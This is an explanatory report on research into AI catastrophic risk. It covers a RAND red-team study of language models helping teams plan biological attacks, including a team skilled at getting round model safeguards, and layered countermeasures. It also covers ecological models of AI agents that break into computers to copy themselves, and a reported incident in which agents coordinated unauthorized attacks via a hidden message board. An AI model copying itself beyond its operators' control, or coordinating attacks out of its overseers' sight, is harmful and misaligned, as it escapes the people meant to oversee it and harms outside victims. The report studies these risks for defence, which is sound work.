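RAND researchers had already tried to measure part of this. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, ran a red-team study, in which researchers act as attackers. Twelve teams of three people each had to plan a biological attack, with three teams assigned to each of four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two large language models, which the study calls A and B. Every team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per member.

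Four experts in biology and four in security then marked each written plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), met for two days to argue about the marks, and marked the plans again. The overall score, called viability, is the geometric mean of the biological mark $b$ and the operational mark $o$:

$$\text{viability} = \sqrt{b \times o}.$$

One plan scored 1.25 for biology and 4.5 for operations. The ordinary average of these scores is 2.88, but the plan's viability score was only 2.37. The lower score makes sense because an attack whose biology doesn't work will fail even with good logistics.

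| Teams | Average viability | Difference from internet only | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internet only | 3.52 | | |
| Internet and model A | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and model B | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| All teams with a model | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the models had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, and these are all well above that. None of the plans reached the "satisfactory" part of the scale.

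Twelve teams is a very small sample, however. The published scores give a 95 percent confidence interval of about −1.2 to +0.8 points for the effect of having a model, which is compatible with models being a moderate hindrance or a moderate help. RAND's summary, that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk", is accurate as long as "measurably" is read as a limit on what the study could detect.

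The result was also partly due to refusals. Model A refused to answer many detailed questions, so its users went back to ordinary web searches. Model B refused less often, but its users had to check its answers. An attacker might have done better with a model that gave detailed, reliable answers, but the experiment could not test that.

The results of three extra teams suggest that a team's members mattered more than its language model. Two of the teams had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25 despite having a model. The third, whose members were skilled at getting around a model's safeguards, scored 5.24, the highest of the 15 teams. However, only four experts scored its plan, and the plan did not go through the two-day discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues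 attributed the plan's high biology score mainly to careful reading of published research, not to the model.

They also examined a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years. Of these, 36 used a biological weapon, or about 0.017 percent (the paper prints 0.0001 percent, which looks like a slip). Those 36 attacks killed an average of 0.25 people each. The record supports the view that such attacks are hard, but almost all of it dates from before anyone could ask a language model for help.

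The experiment used models from the summer of 2023. The teams only planned attacks and did no laboratory work. Mouton and his co-authors did not measure how far the models were from being useful, and they recommended monitoring later models.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, examined later models and reached a more worrying conclusion. They mainly challenge an argument based on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people acquire by practice and cannot easily write down. According to this argument, if making a biological weapon depends on such skill, a chatbot can't supply the most important part, however much information it has. Brent and McKelvey think safety assessments have relied too heavily on this argument.

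Brent and McKelvey start with a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to make an explosive, and with past efforts to document how to produce viruses. From these cases they identify what makes a technical project succeed, and argue that a language model can describe those elements in words. They then talked with three 2024 models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave accurate guidance on a virus-related laboratory task that Brent and McKelvey regard as a test case for other tasks. They conclude that models could already guide a motivated person, and that the benchmarks in use gave a false sense of security because they did not cover the elements the two had identified.

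This is a good argument against assuming that the need for tacit knowledge will keep everyone safe, but it is weaker evidence of how much the risk has grown. One man's success with chemistry does not show that a beginner could succeed with viruses, and people are more likely to remember amateurs who succeeded than those who gave up. Accurate answers in a conversation also don't show how much a model adds to what the same person could find elsewhere, which is what Mouton and colleagues tried to measure. The papers don't really contradict each other, because they cover different models and address different questions. Much stronger models have appeared since both were published.

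### Lathrop's paper on countermeasures

In September 2025, four months after the extinction report, Lathrop and four other researchers published a working paper on what to do about these risks, *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2025). A journal version, *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development*, followed in *Biotechnology and Bioengineering* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026). Neither Moon nor Vermeer is an author.

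Earlier writers had mostly proposed one or a few safeguards at a time. Dettman and colleagues collected these proposals and arranged them in a framework that follows the steps by which someone might use AI to create a biological threat. They then judged how feasible each proposal was and how much good it would do, and chose seven strategies, made up of 12 separate measures:

- removing dangerous knowledge from AI models (five of the 12 measures)
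- filtering what users put into biological design tools, which are specialized AI systems for biology, and what comes out
- using AI agents for biosecurity work
- paying outsiders to find safety flaws
- enforcing the existing rules on materials and equipment
- watching for outbreaks and tracing attacks to their source
- checking metadata and audit logs before a company makes DNA to order

The aim is a layered defence. In a made-up example, three independent safeguards each stop 80 percent of attempts, so only $0.2^3$, or 0.8 percent, get past all three. Real safeguards are not fully independent. Removing knowledge from a model and filtering its answers both fail if the attacker uses a different model that has neither protection. The checks on materials and DNA orders would still apply, which is a good reason to have safeguards at several steps.

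The paper is about misuse of AI in general, not extinction, but some of its strategies would also help in the pathogen scenario. Earlier detection, for example, would give communities more time to isolate themselves.

In August 2026, RAND published another report, with nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. Axios names Steph Guerra as its lead author (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) but mentions no other author, so there is no basis for crediting the report to Moon, Lathrop or Vermeer. Guerra is indirectly linked to Lathrop through Aurelia Attal-Juncqua, one of Lathrop's co-authors on the countermeasures paper. Guerra and Attal-Juncqua both worked on *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026), the proceedings of a RAND workshop.

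The nine measures are meant to control access to dangerous information, make materials harder to get, detect misuse and deter attackers. Guerra told Axios that AI was advancing very fast in biology but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Brent and McKelvey, also at RAND, were more concerned and thought models from 2024 could already guide someone towards a weapon. Guerra worries more about openly available biological tools and data than about those that drug companies keep to themselves. Restricting open data could slow research into cures, so she suggests tiered access, which would let legitimate scientists use the data that is easiest to misuse.

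## Measuring AI risk with models from ecology

Moon's second study of AI risk, *The Ecology of AI Risk*, appeared in the journal npj Complexity in 2026. He wrote it with Edward Geist, Alexander Dolnick Meyer, Aisha Najera, James Holland Jones and Anton Wu. According to the abstract on RAND's website, they derived three risk indicators from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems to illustrate a general method. The paper ends with the limits of the analysis and suggestions for AI governance. The abstract does not include the indicators' names or equations.

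A population model adds births and subtracts deaths. If 100 rabbits have 30 young in a year and 20 rabbits die, the population grows by 10 percent. This growth rate shows whether the rabbits will soon become a problem. For AI, a birth might be the start of a new copy of a system and a death might be a shutdown. The growth rate is a textbook illustration, not necessarily one of the three indicators. An indicator of this kind is calculated from an equation, unlike the capabilities in the 2025 extinction report, which are signs to watch for.

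Geist, the first author, had worked with Moon on nuclear war for RAND's 2024 assessment of global catastrophic risks. He has a doctorate in history and wrote his dissertation on Soviet and American civil defence, according to *Edward Geist*, his profile at CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University. His publications on RAND's page *Edward Geist* are mostly about nuclear strategy, Russia and military AI. One from 2025 is about the limits of what even a superintelligent computer could do.

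Jones is a professor of environmental social sciences at Stanford who trained as a biological anthropologist. He uses demography and models of disease transmission to study how epidemics spread, according to the Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability's page *James Holland Jones*, so he probably contributed the paper's ecology, though the abstract doesn't specify each author's contribution. Najera is probably Aisha Najera Chesler, a RAND mathematician who has designed supply chain measures for the US Army. Lathisms, a project about Hispanic and Latino mathematicians, describes her career in its profile *Aisha Najera Chesler*.

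### Whether AI systems form a population

Geist and colleagues built on earlier work that applies ideas from ecology and evolution to AI. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that competition between companies and between armed forces will favour AI agents that replace people, deceive others and gain power. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument using the biologist Richard Lewontin's principle that natural selection occurs wherever individuals differ, pass on their characteristics and spread at different rates. AI systems meet all three conditions, since developers make many different systems, copy what works and compete for users.

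Cars also meet Lewontin's conditions. Car models differ, manufacturers reuse successful designs, and some designs sell better than others, yet nobody expects cars to evolve out of human control. So meeting these conditions isn't enough to show that AI is dangerous. The danger also depends on who decides which systems get copied.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made this distinction in a 2026 paper on "evolvable AI". In a "breeder" setting, people control which systems reproduce, as a farmer does with cattle, while in an "ecosystem" setting they don't. A critic named Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat, but thought the three had overstated how close it was. In *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026), they appealed to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full certainty is no reason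 to postpone cost-effective measures against serious harm. The principle gives a reason to act early, but it doesn't answer Boudry's point about how close the danger is.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, liked the distinction but thought regulators could do little with it until someone turned it into measurable thresholds. They proposed an "evolvability risk assessment" that would examine both a model and the whole system around it. Indicators like those of Geist and colleagues might supply the numbers for such an assessment.

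Something can also copy itself without evolving. Computer viruses are the usual example. LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, generated 3 billion random sequences of instructions for Avida, a program that simulates digital life, and found 170 that could copy themselves. Most could evolve, but some could not. An indicator of how fast AI systems multiply therefore doesn't measure how readily they evolve. A population that never evolves could still be dangerous if it grew large enough.

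### A critical population size

In *Ecology of AI Agents*, an October 2026 paper from Harvard University and NTT Research, Crawley and Tanaka derived a quantity that could serve as a risk indicator for this kind of growth. They do not cite Geist and colleagues. They worry that AI agents could break into computers and use them to run more agents, which would break into more computers. They point to an incident that OpenAI documented in August 2026, in which agents set up a message board inside the company's systems and used it to share security flaws and coordinate unauthorized attacks on outsiders.

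The population consists of $N$ units. A unit is an active AI system that can help add further units, so a stolen model stored on a disk doesn't count. An attempt to add units takes time $\tau$ on average. During that time the population loses a share $\mu$ of its units, for example because someone shuts them down or their computing budget runs out.

Suppose first that the units work separately. Each has a probability $q$ of succeeding, and a success adds $\kappa$ units on average. Additions minus losses give

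$$\tau\,\frac{dN}{dt} = N(\kappa q - \mu).$$

The population grows if $q$ is greater than $\mu/\kappa$. If $\kappa = 1$ and $\mu = 0.2$, the break-even probability is 20 percent. If each unit has a 10 percent chance of success, 100 units add 10 and lose 20, while 10,000 units add 1,000 and lose 2,000. Both populations shrink by 10 percent, so the starting size doesn't affect whether a population grows.

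Now suppose that all the units work on one shared attempt, which succeeds with probability $p(N)$. A success lets every unit add $\kappa$ more, as it might if one break-in gave all of them access to a large data centre. The equation becomes

$$\tau\,\frac{dN}{dt} = N\bigl[\kappa\,p(N) - \mu\bigr].$$

Everything now depends on how $p(N)$ changes with $N$. Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions, and make three assumptions:

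1. Searching a little deeper always solves the same fraction of the cases that are still failing. The probability of failure therefore falls exponentially with the depth $d$, in proportion to $e^{-\rho d}$, where $\rho$ measures how much depth helps.
2. Each extra level multiplies the number of paths by $B$, so the work needed grows like $B^d$. The depth that a group can reach therefore grows only with the logarithm of its work.
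3. Useful work is proportional to the number of units.

Together these make the probability of failure proportional to $N^{-\beta}$, where $\beta = \rho/\ln B$ is the "collaboration gain". If a laboratory has tested a group of $n$ units and found that it succeeds with probability $s$, the probability that a group of $N$ units fails is

$$1 - p(N) = (1 - s)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\beta}.$$

The population breaks even when $p(N)$ equals $\mu/\kappa$, which means that the probability of failure is $1 - \mu/\kappa$. Solving for $N$ gives the critical population size,

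$$N^{*} = n\left(\frac{1 - s}{1 - \mu/\kappa}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 16 agents succeed 10 percent of the time, the break-even probability is 20 percent, and $\beta$ is 0.035. Then $0.9/0.8 = 1.125$, and raising this to the power $1/0.035$ gives about 28.9. Multiplying by 16 gives a critical size of about 463 agents. The table shows what happens on average during one attempt at different sizes, again with $\kappa = 1$ and $\mu = 0.2$.

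| Units | Chance of success | Added | Lost | Net change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 10.0% | 1.6 | 3.2 | −1.6 |
| 100 | 15.6% | 15.6 | 20 | −4.4 |
| 463 | 20.0% | 92.6 | 92.6 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | 221 | 200 | +21 |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | 2,816 | 2,000 | +816 |

Some animal populations die out below a certain size because their members depend on one another. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee. In 1932, he and Edith Bowen found that goldfish in water containing colloidal silver survived longer in a group than alone.

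A lower critical size is worse, because it means that a smaller group of agents could start to grow. The most important comparison is between the critical size and the number of agents someone plans to run. In this example, a laboratory that tested only 16 agents would see the population die out and might wrongly conclude that 1,000 would also be safe. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but its published results on security tasks only cover teams of up to 16 agents.

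Crawley and Tanaka therefore recommend "ecological red teaming", in which a laboratory measures how well groups of agents of different sizes can hack into systems or copy themselves out of the laboratory's control. The laboratory would also need to estimate how many units a success adds and how quickly defenders remove them. They also propose "population pacing", which means increasing the number of agents gradually and keeping it below the estimated critical size. They do not claim that any existing group of agents is close to that size.

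### How far to trust the number

Moon's paper on supply networks examined how errors in the data affect a computed ranking. Data errors matter here too, because the exponent $1/\beta$, about 29 in the example, greatly magnifies small ones. Suppose a laboratory runs the 16-agent test 100 times and sees 10 successes, which gives a standard error of 3 percentage points. The critical size is about 180 if the true success rate is 13 percent, but about 1,200 if it is 7 percent.

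The collaboration gain is also uncertain. Crawley and Tanaka fitted it to OpenAI's published results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on a benchmark that requires agents to exploit known software flaws. The fitted values range from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, the critical size would be between about 90 and 1,800. On a benchmark of difficult web searches, the fitted values were higher, between 0.11 and 0.33. Each fit has only three data points, and neither benchmark tests whether agents can add more agents. Crawley and Tanaka use the fits only to check that the model is consistent with the data, which seems appropriate.

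The shape of the curve could be wrong too. If the useful work levels off as the group grows, perhaps because all the agents report to one coordinator, the critical size in one version of the example rises to about 550. But if the collaboration gain is below about 0.026, which is within the range of the fits, no population grows. If crowding makes very large groups less effective, only populations between about 760 and 2,600 grow. Adding agents could then stop the growth, though the agents could avoid this by splitting into smaller groups.

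The equation also describes only average growth, and the result of a single shared attempt depends heavily on luck. With $\kappa = 1$ and $\mu = 0.2$, a success multiplies the population by 1.8 and a failure multiplies it by 0.8. Near the critical size of 463 units, about one attempt in five succeeds. One success and four failures multiply the population by $1.8 \times 0.8^4$, or about 0.74, so a typical population shrinks. The average holds steady only because a few lucky populations grow very large. A typical population would need a success rate of about 27.5 percent to hold steady, which requires nearly 7,800 units. The gap is much smaller if each success adds fewer units and losses are proportionally smaller. So 463 is a reasonable warning level, but crossing it would not make growth certain.

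### Systems that people sell and switch off

Some ecological assumptions suit AI better than they suit animals. A new copy of a model can work at full ability immediately, while a newborn animal has to grow up before it can breed, so a plain count is more informative for copies of a model than for animals.

Births are a poorer fit. Most AI agents run because someone pays for them, so their numbers depend on customers and the supply of computing power. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) builds this into a model of selection. The individual is an AI instance with a fixed amount of computing power, and its "offspring" are the instances carried into the next cycle. Instances earn revenue and attention, which can support more instances. Fast growth in such a population may only mean that the product is good. It is a much clearer sign of danger among unauthorized agents,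 the kind that Crawley and Tanaka model.

They also assume that the population loses the same share of its units however large it becomes. In practice, 10,000 intruders are easier to notice than 16, and defenders would probably respond more strongly. In the table above, growth at 10,000 units would stop if the share lost rose from 20 percent to a little over 28 percent. Crawley and Tanaka suggest extending the model so that the loss rate depends on population size.

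If a company withdraws a model or cancels a set of stolen credentials, all the agents that rely on it may shut down at once, much as one hard winter can kill most of a population of birds. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* represents this with a "shock" that affects all instances together, after which they need to be restored before they can reproduce. However, nobody can shut down every copy of a model that anyone can download and run.

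The number of computers to break into is also limited, so growth could not continue forever. This limit matters less for the threshold, because a population could do a great deal of harm before reaching it.

AI differs from biology most in heredity. Animals don't pass on learned skills through their genes, but a developer can build what one AI system has learned into the next. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls this inheritance "Lamarckian", after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, and models how it changes the speed of adaptation. AI generations are also short. According to *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, 25 to 120 of them fit in one human generation. Ecologists can often treat a species' abilities as fixed while counting its members, but for AI this assumption is safe only until the next upgrade. If a new model raised the success rate of 16 agents from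 10 to 12 percent, the critical size in Crawley and Tanaka's example would fall from 463 to about 244. They therefore want laboratories to re-estimate the critical size for every new generation of models.
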